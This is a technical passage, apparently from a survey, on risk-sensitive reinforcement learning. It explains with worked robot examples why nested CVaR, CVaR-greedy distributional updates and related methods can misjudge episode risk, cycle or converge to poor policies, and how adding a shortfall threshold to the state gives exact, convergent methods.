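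CVaR equals the lowest average achievable by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 0.05, the limit is a factor of 20. The gap arises because static CVaR applies this limit once, to whole episodes, while nested CVaR applies it again at every crossing. Under nested CVaR, an accident with probability 1 in 20 therefore becomes certain at each crossing, and a sequence of k accidents can become 20ᵏ times as likely.

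In Lim and Malik's example (a), this excess caution changes a decision. An agent chooses between a sure payment of ε = 0.01 and a gamble that pays 1 unless two setbacks occur in a row, each with probability p = 0.3. There is no discounting, and α = 0.2. The gamble fails in 9% of episodes, so the worst 20% of episodes contain 9 percentage points of failures and 11 of successes, and the static CVaR is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55.

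As in the brake-and-latch example, each setback is likely enough to make up the whole tail at its own step, so the nested value of the gamble is 0. The agent therefore chooses a certain 0.01 over a gamble that averages 0.91.

Nesting errs in the other direction in their example (b), where the gamble pays 1 only if two steps both succeed. If each step succeeds with probability 0.65 and α = 0.5, the gamble succeeds in only 42% of episodes, so the worst half is all failures and the static CVaR is 0. After a first success, however, failures make up only 35 of the 50 percentage points in the tail, so the CVaR there is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. Using 0.3 as the value of a first success, the same calculation at the start gives the gamble a nested CVaR of 0.15 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.09. An agent that maximises nested CVaR would therefore choose the gamble over a sure payment of 0.01, although the sure payment has the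 higher static CVaR.

The same thing can happen at more cautious levels. If each step fails 3% of the time and α = 0.05, then 5.9% of episodes fail, so the static CVaR is again 0, but the nested value is 0.16.

Both errors arise because nesting uses the same α in every state. In (a), the worst fifth of all episodes can include two-thirds of those that suffer a first setback, but nesting averages over only the worst fifth of those episodes. In (b), the worst half of all episodes includes only 23% of those that pass the first step, but nesting averages over the worst 50% of those that pass, which include some successes.

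### Exponential utility of the total return

The entropic measure has a special advantage. Without discounting, applying it at every step (the nested version) gives the same number as applying it once to the total return (the static version), because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

With discounting, the nested entropic measure differs from the entropic measure of the whole return. The entropic score of γW at risk aversion θ equals γ times the score of W at risk aversion γθ. A recursion for the exponential utility of the whole discounted return must therefore use risk aversion γθ for the next state's value, γ²θ for the one after that, and so on, while the nested measure uses θ at every step.

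For the robot with θ = 0.1, the ramp scores 0.58 on the first crossing and the corridor scores 1. At the next crossing, two steps later, the effective risk aversion is 0.025 and the ramp scores 1.17. To maximise the exponential utility of its whole return, the robot should take the corridor once and the ramp on every later crossing, because discounting makes later accidents less serious. Under the nested measure, the robot takes the corridor every time.

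In *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) make the update converge by treating the risk aversion as part of the state. They start one sequence of estimates from the lowest conceivable return and another from the highest. The correct value lies between the two estimates, which differ by at most 2γⁿr/(1 − γ) after n rounds, where r is the largest absolute reward.

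Bäuerle and colleagues also proved that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops changing after a finite number of steps, as the robot's does. Earlier work had stated this result, but they found that its proof relied on a false inequality and wrote a new proof. The result can fail with infinitely many states. In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) say that discounted problems of this kind are hard to solve because the policy changes over time.

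The nested and whole-return criteria are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) proves that the nested entropic update is a γ-contraction. It also states that the update's fixed point gives the expected exponential utility of the discounted return, which is not true in general. Suppose the only reward comes two steps from now, and a coin toss just before it decides whether it is 0 or −10. With γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.4, the expectation of e^(−θ × return) is 1.86, but the fixed point is 2.05. The nested criterion is more pessimistic because it applies the full θ to the gamble before discounting it all the way back to the present. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the fixed point more cautiously, as a "tractable surrogate" for the whole-return criterion in certain problems.

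The contraction proof doesn't depend on that interpretation. In an example from Thoppe and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a permanent state worth −100. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises the mean values the risky action at 0.92 and chooses it. The nested entropic update with θ = 0.1 gives the same action a value of −47.59, because it multiplies the bad state's probability of 0.01 by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so that state dominates the estimate.

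Many control problems instead run indefinitely without discounting, and the total return has no finite value. The natural quantity is then the growth rate of E[e^(−θ × total reward)], which in the long run changes by a constant factor λ per step. The Bellman equation becomes multiplicative:

λh(x) = E[e^(−θR) h(X′)],

where h assigns a positive number to each state. For a fixed policy, this is an eigenvalue problem, in which a matrix must return a list of numbers unchanged except for a common factor. The risk-adjusted reward per step is −(1/θ) ln λ. For the robot with θ = 0.1, it is 2.29 on the ramp and 2.5 in the corridor.

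Multiplying h by a constant gives another solution, so the largest error in any entry is the wrong way to measure distance. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) uses Hilbert's projective metric, which compares two lists by the ratios of their entries and ignores any common factor. The paper's algorithm repeatedly applies a sampled version of the update and rescales the result. The exact update contracts in this metric, but this may take several steps because each state's estimate must first influence all the others.

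Mirza and colleagues proved that an error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. They describe this as the first finite-time guarantee for learning in this setting without a model of the environment. But the constants can be very large. When the agent also optimises its policy, their bound on the number of steps per contraction can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful for large problems.

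### Learning nested values from samples

The exact updates require the transition probabilities, which a learning agent rarely has. An agent estimating a mean can use a single observed transition instead, because r + γV(x′) equals the exact update on average. This doesn't work for CVaR, because the CVaR of a single number is the number itself, so an agent that averages such estimates learns the mean.

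No other way of processing a single observation removes the bias. Suppose a reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average of any function of one observed reward is then linear in p. But CVaR at α = 0.2 stays at 0 until p reaches 0.8 and then rises to 1, so no such average can equal it for every p.

Ruszczyński and Yang avoid the problem by estimating a different score. Their mini-batch risk mapping defines the score as the average value of the risk measure over all possible samples of N next states, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate. They proved that the mapping keeps the original measure's monotonicity and its treatment of sure amounts, so the corresponding nested update is still a γ-contraction.

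However, its fixed point is no longer nested CVaR. The table gives the mini-batch score of one ramp crossing at α = 0.1.

| Batch size N | Score of one ramp crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 10 | −3.62 |
| 100 | −4.98 |
| Exact CVaR | −5 |

The mini-batch score is never below the exact CVaR. The maximum formula for CVaR uses the s that gives the largest result for each batch separately, which can only raise the average. Small batches therefore understate risk. With N = 1 the robot would take the ramp, but N = 2 is enough to make it take the corridor.

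The method also needs several next states drawn from the same starting point, which a simulator can supply but a single run in the real world can't. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) keep the original nested measure as the target. They estimate its update by combining random samples with convex optimisation, and prove that the estimate converges to the exact update as the number of samples grows.

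Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, instead let the agent choose the threshold s as an extra action. Once s is fixed, the maximum formula contains only an ordinary expectation, so single transitions give unbiased estimates, and the update is a contraction. But their measure uses a narrower notion of risk. It applies CVaR to each immediate reward and then averages over the states the agent might reach. In Lim and Malik's example (a), it gives the gamble 0.7, because it averages a score of 0 after a first setback with a score of 1 otherwise, compared with 0.55 for the static CVaR and 0 for the nested value.

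The entropic measure has a milder version of the sampling problem, since it takes the logarithm of an expectation. Thoppe and colleagues solved it by using a fast-learning estimate of that expectation to update a slower-learning estimate of the values. They proved that the values converge with probability 1. If a simulator supplies independent samples of every state and action, the error after n updates shrinks at a rate that can come arbitrarily close to 1/√n.

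Their second algorithm learns the exponentials directly and needs only one estimate per state and action. It also converges with probability 1, but the proof is harder because the exact update contracts errors measured on a logarithmic scale, while the algorithm adds its corrections on the original scale. They obtained a convergence rate only for a simplified version with a single number.

Other work studies how much data the nested entropic criterion requires. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) gives bounds for agents with a simulator, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives near-optimal bounds. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) covers agents that must learn from a fixed set of past data.

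## Choosing actions by the CVaR of learned distributions

Nested CVaR converges but can misjudge the risk of a whole episode. An agent that learns return distributions can try to avoid this by estimating the CVaR of the remaining return for each action and taking the action with the highest CVaR. But each distribution depends on the actions the agent will take later. When those choices change, the distributions change too, and the contraction proof for a fixed policy no longer applies.

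### Choosing by the mean

Changes in which action the agent prefers can increase the error in its learned distributions even when it maximizes only average return. In an example from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, one state always leads to another, where the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble. Suppose the gamble returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, so it is better by 0.01 on average. Suppose also that every estimate is correct except the gamble's, whose two outcomes are both 0.02 too low. The agent then prefers the certain 0, so the update gives the earlier state a return of 0 instead of the gamble's distribution. The largest W₁ error rises from 0.02 to 1.

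This error disappears in the next round because the same update corrects the gamble's payoffs. But when two actions have exactly equal means, as with the ramp and the corridor earlier, the distributions can keep flipping forever.

The means converge in either case. The mean of R + γZ(X′) depends on the next state's distribution only through its mean, and the agent picks the action with the highest mean. The means therefore follow the ordinary Bellman update, which is a γ-contraction. The paper also proves that, with finitely many states and actions, the distributions approach the set of return distributions that sequences of optimal policies can produce. An estimate that keeps flipping therefore ends up close to the return distribution of some plan with the highest possible mean. If the agent breaks ties among optimal policies by a fixed order of preference, the update has a single fixed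 point.

### Choosing by CVaR

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a neural network that estimates the return at any quantile level requested. To estimate an action's CVaR, the agent draws levels at random between 0 and α and averages the corresponding returns. The agent takes the action with the highest result. It also uses the same rule inside the update, to decide which of the next state's distributions to bootstrap from. Without the network, this is the CVaR-greedy operator:

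(TZ)(x, a) = the distribution of R + γZ(X′, A′),

where A′ is the action in state X′ whose estimated distribution has the highest CVaR. The agent keeps a distribution Z(x, a) for every action in every state. The update passes on the whole distribution of the chosen action and uses CVaR only to make the choice.

The argument that worked for the means fails here, because the CVaR of R + γZ(X′, A′) depends on the whole shape of the next distribution. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with α = 0.1 and no discounting. A gamble pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. After taking it once, the agent either takes it again or accepts a certain −10. Each option has a CVaR of −10 on its own, so the agent is indifferent between them. But the CVaR of the total is 79 if the agent gambles again and −20 if it accepts the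 certain loss. Two identical sets of estimates can therefore differ by 99 in CVaR after one update if the tie is broken differently in each. A contraction would have kept the difference at 0, so the update is not a contraction in CVaR.

CVaR avoids this problem at its two extremes. At α = 1 it is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the worst possible return, both of which can be defined recursively. The worst return from a state is the lowest possible value of the reward plus γ times the worst return from the next state.

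### Settling on the wrong plan

Zhou and colleagues use such examples to prove a theorem about risk measures that reweight quantiles, including CVaR. It shows that unless the measure is the mean or an affine function of it, repeating the greedy update is not guaranteed to find the policy with the best static risk, and the risk of the estimates may not converge to the best achievable value.

Their main example has three states, and the last one ends the episode. In each of the other two, the agent either takes the gamble above or accepts a sure loss of 5. The table lists the four fixed plans and their CVaR at α = 0.1.

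| First action | Second action | Possible totals | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| gamble | gamble | 200 (81%), 90 (18%), −20 (1%) | 79 |
| gamble | pay 5 | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | −15 |
| pay 5 | gamble | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | −15 |
| pay 5 | pay 5 | −10 | −10 |

(The paper's main table prints the 79 as 7.9, but its appendix has the correct figure.)

In the second state, gambling has a CVaR of −10 and paying has −5, so the agent plans to pay. Given that plan, gambling in the first state has a CVaR of −15 and paying has −10, so the agent pays there as well. It loses 10 for certain, although gambling twice has a CVaR of 79 and an average of 178. Gambling twice has a higher CVaR than gambling once because two gambles rarely both go wrong, while a single gamble's bad outcome makes up the whole worst tenth of its possibilities. An agent that looks only at the return still to come cannot take account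 of the gamble it has already made.

The estimates in this example settle after two rounds. Zhou and colleagues also say the operator fails to converge at all, but their proof relies on an agent that, in each round, randomly breaks the tie between two actions with a CVaR of −10. If the agent always broke the tie the same way, its estimates would settle there too.

Lim and Malik's example (c) shows that the wrong answers can arise even when the best plan depends only on the current state, so the history dependence of static CVaR does not explain them. The agent receives a reward of 1 and finishes with probability 0.7. Otherwise it suffers a setback and must choose between a sure 0.01 and a second attempt, which gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. There is no discounting, and α = 0.2.

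After a setback, the second attempt fails with probability 0.3, so the worst fifth of outcomes are all failures. The attempt's CVaR is therefore 0, and the agent takes the sure 0.01 instead. Measured from the start of the episode, the agent's return is then 0.01 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, so the CVaR is 0.01. If the agent always made the second attempt, only 9% of episodes would fail, and the CVaR would be 0.11/0.2 = 0.55.

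The sure payment is the best choice under nested CVaR, so in this example the CVaR-greedy agent finds the nested optimum and misses the static one. In example (a), where the agent has to choose before either setback, it takes the gamble for its CVaR of 0.55. This is the static optimum, but nested CVaR favours the sure payment. Muni and colleagues say that such methods are optimal for neither objective, although in each example the agent misses only one of the two optima.

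### An endless cycle

Estimates can also fail to settle when there are no ties, as this constructed example shows. A robot at the foot of the ramp can either stop, in which case it receives −10 and the episode ends, or continue. If it continues, it tips over with probability 0.05, which gives it −12 and ends the episode. Otherwise it receives 2 and returns to the same position. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, with all return estimates starting at 0.

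After one round, the estimate for "stop" is −10, where it stays. The table follows the estimate for "continue".

| Round | Estimated returns from continuing | CVaR | Action with the higher CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 (5%), 2 (95%) | −5 | continue |
| 2 | −12 (5%), −8.8 (4.75%), 3.8 (90.25%) | −10.085 | stop |
| 3 | −12 (5%), −7 (95%) | −9.5 | continue |
| 4 | −12 (5%), −8.8 (4.75%), −4.3 (90.25%) | −10.2875 | stop |
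| 5 | −12 (5%), −7 (95%) | −9.5 | continue |

Round 5 repeats round 3, so the estimates alternate between −9.5 and −10.2875 forever.

The cycle arises because crossing is worth the risk only if the robot plans to stop afterwards. In that case, the worst tenth of outcomes is half accidents and half returns of −7, so the CVaR is −9.5, which is better than stopping at once. If the robot plans to cross again, accidents on the second crossing replace almost all of the −7 returns in the tail with returns of −8.8. The CVaR then falls below −10, which makes crossing worse than stopping at once.

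A different starting guess would not help, because the update has no fixed point. If the robot stopped at a fixed point, continuing would have to score no more than −10, but it scores −9.5. If the robot continued, its estimate would have to be the true return from continuing forever, whose CVaR is −10.33, so it would prefer to stop. Every starting guess leads to the same two-round cycle. The gaps between the two actions' scores are 0.5 and 0.29, too large for tie-breaking rules or small rounding errors to matter.

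The best plan is to continue once and then stop, which gives a CVaR of −9.5. No rule based on the state alone can produce this plan, because the robot is in the same state both times. In the odd rounds from the third onwards, the robot's estimate is −9.5, the value of this plan. But a robot that acts on those estimates continues every time and has a true CVaR of −10.33. Any safety certificate based on the estimates would therefore depend on the round in which training stopped.

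Nested CVaR does converge on this problem. Its update for continuing is V → −5 + 0.45V, which converges to −9.09, so the nested agent continues forever. That policy has a static CVaR of −10.33, which is worse than stopping at once. Nested CVaR therefore settles on a worse policy for the robot than the one chosen in half the rounds of the cycle.

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* left open whether policies with some randomness would behave more stably under greedy improvement. In this example, they can stop the cycle. If the robot continues with probability 0.585 on each visit, continuing and stopping both have a CVaR of −10, so both are greedy and the estimates can stay the same. But the policy's CVaR from the start is −10.58, which is worse than always stopping, because its worst tenth of episodes includes both accidents when the robot continues and returns of −10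 when it stops.

### Two answers that both sustain themselves

In other problems the estimates converge, but the limit depends on their initial values. In another constructed example, a robot chooses between two tasks at every step, forever. The reliable task gives a reward of 0.5, and the risky one gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Let γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05.

If every estimate starts at 0, the future looks certain. The worst 5% of a single risky task's outcomes are then all failures, so that task adds 0 to the CVaR, while the reliable task adds 0.5. The robot therefore plans to take the reliable task. Each update raises the estimates but leaves the future looking certain, so the robot keeps planning to take the reliable task. The estimates rise to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 and stay there.

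A robot that always takes the risky task earns 90 on average. Good and bad luck largely cancel over many steps, so the CVaR of its return is still about 85.3. If the estimates start from this policy's distribution, they stay there too. Switching to the reliable task for one step would add 0.5 for certain but delay the rest of the return, which lowers the CVaR of that part by 1%, or about 0.85. The overall CVaR would fall by about 0.35, so the robot keeps choosing the risky task.

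The difference depends on whether the rest of the future is certain. If it is, failing the one risky task is the worst that can happen, but if the future already contains many risky tasks, one more failure only slightly changes an uncertain total. The effect already appears with two tasks and no discounting. At α = 0.05, one risky task has a CVaR of 0, but two together have a CVaR of 0.8 because both fail only 1% of the time.

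The CVaR-greedy operator thus has two fixed points in this problem. A contraction has only one, so the operator is not a contraction in any metric. Changing the metric, which helped with the categorical representation, cannot help here.

Each fixed point is accurate for its own policy, because once the greedy choice stops changing, the update is the one for a fixed policy, and its only fixed point is that policy's true return distribution. The robot that has settled on 50 will get exactly 50, so comparing its estimates with its actual returns would not reveal that a policy with a CVaR of 85 exists. Starting the estimates at zero, a common default, leads to the worse fixed point.

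### Episodes of fixed length

Cycling requires the agent to revise the same decision repeatedly. If every episode ends after a fixed number of steps and the agent keeps separate estimates for each number of steps remaining, the recursion starts with the last decision and works backwards. It calculates each decision once, using later decisions that no longer change. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, it therefore always finishes, though its answer can still be wrong.

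Suppose the robot at the ramp has at most two decisions left, after which the episode ends with no further penalty. At the last decision it would continue, because −5 is better than −10. Continuing now would therefore score −10.085, so it stops for −10. The best plan is again to continue once and then stop, for −9.5. The recursion produces this plan with three decisions left, but with four the robot again stops at once. The recursion is right for every odd number of decisions and wrong for every even one, so the choice that cycled over training rounds now depends arbitrarily on the length of the episode.

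The robot with two tasks makes a similar mistake over five steps without discounting. Working backwards, it chooses the reliable task every time, for a total of 2.5, even though choosing the risky task all five times would give a CVaR of 2.82.

### Keeping only one step of randomness

*One-step distributional reinforcement learning* makes greedy improvement converge by keeping only the randomness of the next transition and replacing the return after it with the next state's mean value. The update is a γ-contraction in every Wasserstein distance, both for a fixed policy and under greedy improvement. It remains a γ-contraction in W₁ after projection onto a grid of fixed atoms.

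Bäuerle and Vasileiadis (2026) say in *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* that the method converges almost surely even when several policies are optimal. This removes the flipping caused by ties under the mean-greedy operator.

The method does not solve the CVaR problem. Under greedy improvement, its fixed point for an action is the distribution of

R + γV*(X′),

where V* is the best achievable mean value. Later risks are missing from this distribution, and the future it assumes is that of an agent that maximises the mean. If the robot with two tasks chose by the CVaR of these distributions, it would assume a mean of 90 from the next step onwards. The reliable task would score 0.5 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.6 and the risky one 89.1. The robot would take the reliable task at every step and receive 50, while its estimate remained at 89.6.

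At the ramp, the corresponding figure for continuing is −0.97. The robot would continue forever, and the true CVaR of that policy is −10.33. The estimates converge in both problems but greatly understate the risk of the policy the robot would follow.

### Choosing by the shortfall below a moving threshold

Lim and Malik instead change the rule for choosing actions. In the maximum formula for CVaR, the best policy for a fixed threshold s is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below s. At the start of an episode, the agent takes the action with the highest CVaR and sets s to the α-quantile of that action's distribution. After each reward r, it updates the threshold to (s − r)/γ, which the rest of its return must reach to meet the original target, and takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the new threshold.

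The modified operator applies this rule inside the update. It assigns a threshold ψ(x) to each state, adjusts the threshold for the reward, and bootstraps from the next action with the smallest expected shortfall below the adjusted threshold.

In example (c), the threshold is 1, the 20% quantile of the best plan's return. The reward after a setback is 0, so the threshold stays at 1. The second attempt has an expected shortfall of 0.3, compared with 0.99 for the sure payment, so the agent makes the attempt and achieves the CVaR of 0.55.

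With the right threshold, the rule also ends the cycle at the ramp. The best plan returns −12 or −7, and its 10% quantile is −7. With ψ = −7, a safe crossing changes the threshold to (−7 − 2)/0.9 = −10. Stopping then has no shortfall, while accidents give continuing an expected shortfall of at least 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The update therefore always selects stopping after one crossing, and from any starting guess the estimate for continuing reaches −9.5 by the second round. Because its threshold changes as rewards arrive, the robot then carries out the best plan, which no rule based on the state alone could do.

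Lim and Malik's formal guarantees are narrower. Lim and Malik assume that the policy with the best static CVaR is unique and depends only on the state, and that each ψ(x) is a threshold the agent would meet while following that policy. The modified update then leaves the policy's return distributions unchanged for the actions the policy takes. A stronger condition, covering thresholds reached through other actions, extends this result to all actions. The best policy is not unique in Zhou and colleagues' three-state problem. After the agent receives 100 from the first gamble, its total stays at or above 90 whichever action it takes next, so several policies share the CVaR of 79.

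In practice, nobody knows the right thresholds before solving the problem. Lim and Malik's learning algorithm uses thresholds that it derives from its current estimates and records during the agent's episodes. Estimates and thresholds therefore change together, and errors in one affect the other. Lim and Malik point out that stored thresholds can become outdated when the policy's return distribution changes significantly.

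The modified operator still had no convergence proof when Zhou and colleagues discussed it a year later, and none appears to have been published since.

### Values that depend on the history

Zhou and colleagues' own remedy is to learn a separate distribution for every history of states and actions. Each distribution describes the return of the whole episode, including rewards from steps already taken, and the agent chooses the action that gives this total the highest CVaR. In their three-state problem, an agent that has gambled once now compares a CVaR of 79 for gambling again with −15 for paying, and it gambles both times.

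They proved that the update is a γ-contraction for a fixed policy, and that if the agent evaluates its policy completely before improving it greedily, no improvement step lowers the CVaR. They also argued that this process stops only at an optimal policy. If the agent instead applies the greedy update directly to arbitrary estimates, they showed only that the largest difference in CVaR does not grow, which leaves open whether the estimates converge.

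The results assume that each action leads to a known next state, so that all randomness comes from the rewards. They depend heavily on this assumption because each action then extends the history in exactly one way, and the CVaR of the whole episode is the same for the longer history as for the shorter one. If the next state is random, the agent must combine the distributions from several histories, and the CVaR of the combination cannot be calculated from their separate CVaRs alone.

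The method would fail in example (c), which has such a random transition. After a setback, the reward so far is 0, so the total reward has a CVaR of 0 if the agent makes the second attempt and 0.01 if it takes the sure payment. The agent would take the sure payment, as the CVaR-greedy agent does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method is restricted to deterministic transitions and note that some problems with random transitions can be rewritten to have deterministic ones.

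Their histories also omit the rewards the agent received. In the example with the fragile item, if a breakage appears only as a penalty of 20 and not in the state, the robot has to choose the same route whether or not the item broke. Its best CVaR is then −9, compared with −8.85 for a robot that can respond to the penalty.

Finally, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with each step. With two actions per step and deterministic transitions, there are over a million after 20 steps. In one of their tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave the network only the last ten steps.

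In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues avoid policies that depend on the full history because learning them can be intractable. They also cite a result that dynamic programming with whole distributions on the original states can solve only the problems that ordinary dynamic programming can. But for static CVaR, the running total that Bäuerle and Ott added to the state can replace the full history.

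## Adding the reward collected so far to the state

In the ramp problem, the best plan is to continue once and then stop, which no rule based on the state alone can express. *Markov Decision Processes with Average‐Value‐at‐Risk criteria* gives an exact method for finding the policy with the best static CVaR, using the reward collected so far.

### A threshold and an ordinary decision problem

The method starts from the formula for CVaR as a maximum, which makes the best achievable static CVaR the maximum of s − E[(s − Z)₊]/α over both policies and s. The order of the two maximizations doesn't matter, so the agent can fix a threshold s, find the policy that minimizes E[(s − Z)₊], the expected shortfall below s, and search over s last.

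For a fixed s, suppose the next reward is R and the return after it is Z′. Then

(s − R − γZ′)₊ = γ((s − R)/γ − Z′)₊.

Apart from the factor γ, falling short of s now is the same as falling short of (s − R)/γ from the next state. An agent that stores the current threshold next to the state thus faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Let w(x, s) be the smallest expected shortfall below s that any policy can achieve from state x. It satisfies

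w(x, s) = min over a of γE[w(X′, (s − R)/γ)].

The agent starts with the threshold s that maximises s − w(x, s)/α. It then takes the minimising action at each step and updates the threshold after each reward. Bäuerle and Ott proved that no policy that uses the full history does better.

In the ramp problem, stopping gives −10 and an accident gives −12. As in Lim and Malik's method, a starting threshold of −7 becomes −10 after a safe crossing, so the robot can then stop without any shortfall. An accident falls short by 5 and happens in 5% of cases, so crossing and then stopping has an expected shortfall of 0.25, compared with 3 for stopping at once. At α = 0.1, this plan's score is −7 − 0.25/0.1 = −9.5.

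As a function of the starting threshold, the score has three separate peaks:

| Starting threshold | Best plan | Expected shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | stop at once | 0 | −10 |
| −7 | continue once, then stop | 0.25 | −9.5 |
| −4.3 | continue twice, then stop | 0.599 | −10.29 |

Between the first two peaks, the score drops to about −10.95. A search that began at −10 and accepted only improvements would return a policy in which the robot stops at once. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the function of s is not convex in general. But they also show that it can be no steeper than 1 + 1/α, so a search over a fine enough grid of thresholds will find a score close to the best one.

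The threshold also explains why the plan looked wrong halfway through. In the fragile-item example, the best starting threshold is 1. If the item is intact, the threshold stays at 1, which the corridor always reaches. If the item breaks, the penalty of 20 raises the threshold to 21. Neither route can reach 21, so the expected shortfall is 21 minus the average return, and the robot takes the ramp because its average return is higher.

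After the breakage, a robot that recalculated its CVaR would abandon this plan, but one that recalculated its shortfall below 21 would keep it. Bäuerle and Ott offer the second approach as a time-consistent interpretation of CVaR, in which the agent commits to a threshold instead of a risk level.

### Why an estimate of zero reproduces itself

If every episode has a fixed number of steps, the recursion can start after the last reward, when the shortfall below the current threshold s is s₊ = max(s, 0). An endless problem has no last step, and its update has no reward term, so bounded guesses shrink to zero.

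Muni and colleagues proved that zero is then the only bounded fixed point. Suppose that no estimate exceeds B in size at any state and threshold. Each new estimate is γ times an average of old ones, so none exceeds γB after one round or γⁿB after n rounds. A fixed point stays the same after each round, so the largest size B of any bounded fixed point must satisfy B ≤ γB, which means B = 0.

The result is misleading if the agent relies on it. With w = 0, the score s − w/α equals s, so the search over thresholds picks the largest threshold it is allowed to try. An agent that searches up to 1,000 would report a CVaR of 1,000. All actions also have the same estimated shortfall, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

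The argument does not apply to the correct function, because that function grows without limit as s increases. If s is above every possible return, every outcome falls short of s, and the smallest expected shortfall is s minus the highest achievable mean return.

Bäuerle and Ott's convergence proof covers only guesses of a similar shape. A guess must never decrease as s increases, nor rise faster than s. It must be zero when s is below every possible return, and equal to s minus a constant that depends only on the state when s is above every possible return. Any two such guesses are a finite distance apart, and the update keeps them within the class and shrinks that distance by a factor of γ, so by Banach's theorem the guesses converge to the correct function. Bäuerle and Ott start from the shortfall s₊, which qualifies because they write the problem in terms of costs, so returns are never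 positive. Muni and colleagues see no clear way to keep the estimates of a learning algorithm or a neural network inside the class.

### Spreading the shortfall over the steps

Muni and colleagues avoid the restriction by estimating a different quantity,

v(x, s) = s₊ − w(x, s).

This is the amount by which the best policy reduces the expected shortfall, compared with receiving no further rewards. A return cannot change the shortfall by more than its own size, so v always lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward. Substituting v into the recursion for w gives the update

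(Tv)(x, s) = max over a of E[s₊ − (s − R)₊ + γv(X′, (s − R)/γ)].

The difference s₊ − (s − R)₊ acts as an immediate reward, equal to the amount by which R reduces the shortfall. Subtracting the updates of two guesses at v cancels these rewards, as in the ordinary Bellman update, and leaves γ times an average difference between the guesses. The update is therefore a γ-contraction on all bounded functions, so repeating it converges to the correct v from any bounded start, including zero.

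The table follows an example from the paper with γ = 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0. The rewards are 1, −3, 1, and then 0 forever.

| Step | Reward | Threshold before the reward | Immediate reward, original update | Immediate reward, new update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With discounting, the new rewards add up to −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. This matches the shortfall, since the return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which is 0.25 below 0. Under the original update, the agent would never learn of the shortfall, because that update counts it only after the last step and here there is no last step.

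The new rewards can still be rare. In the ramp problem with a starting threshold of −7, the best plan yields a reward of −5 when the robot tips over and 0 otherwise.

### The cost of a grid

An exact solution would need a value for every real threshold. The agent can ignore thresholds beyond ±r_max/(1 − γ), because v is constant on either side of that range. Within the range, a table can hold only a grid of thresholds, and (s − R)/γ usually lands between two grid points.

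Muni and colleagues analyse two versions of the update, one that always rounds the new threshold up and one that always rounds it down. Both are γ-contractions. If rewards are never positive, which the designer can arrange by subtracting a constant from all of them, the two fixed points lie on either side of the correct function. With grid spacing Δ, each version gives the best CVaR to within

γΔ / (α(1 − γ)).

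Rounding errors accumulate over successive steps, which produces the factor γ/(1 − γ), and the search over thresholds adds a factor of 1/α. To guarantee a 5% CVaR accurate to within a tenth of r_max/(1 − γ), the grid for every state needs 1,800 intervals on each side of zero at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99.

Rounding up is also safer because the agent's true CVaR is at least as high as the estimate, provided it follows the resulting policy and rounds its threshold the same way as it acts. Rounding down gives an upper bound on the CVaR any policy could achieve, so the gap between the two estimates shows how much CVaR the agent might be losing because of the grid.

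The method also suits learning from samples. Unlike the nested update, its update contains only an expectation, so one observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of it. The same transition can update every threshold on the grid, because the reward determines where each threshold moves.

Muni and colleagues proved that their version of Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the fixed point of the rounded update if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes meet the usual conditions. A single run covers all risk levels, because the agent uses α only to choose its starting threshold.

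### Learning distributions with a running total

The CVaR-greedy agent learned a distribution of future returns but ignored the rewards it had already received. Ávila Pires and colleagues add those rewards to the state in a method they call distributional dynamic programming. Their agent keeps a return distribution for each pair of a state and a stock c, which is the running total with its sign chosen so that c = −s. The agent uses a measure K to score the distribution of c + G, where G is the return still to come, and takes the action with the highest score. For CVaR, K is the average of min(c + G, 0), which is the negative of G's expected shortfall below s.

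K has to satisfy two conditions if episodes have a fixed maximum length, and a third if they are endless and discounted.

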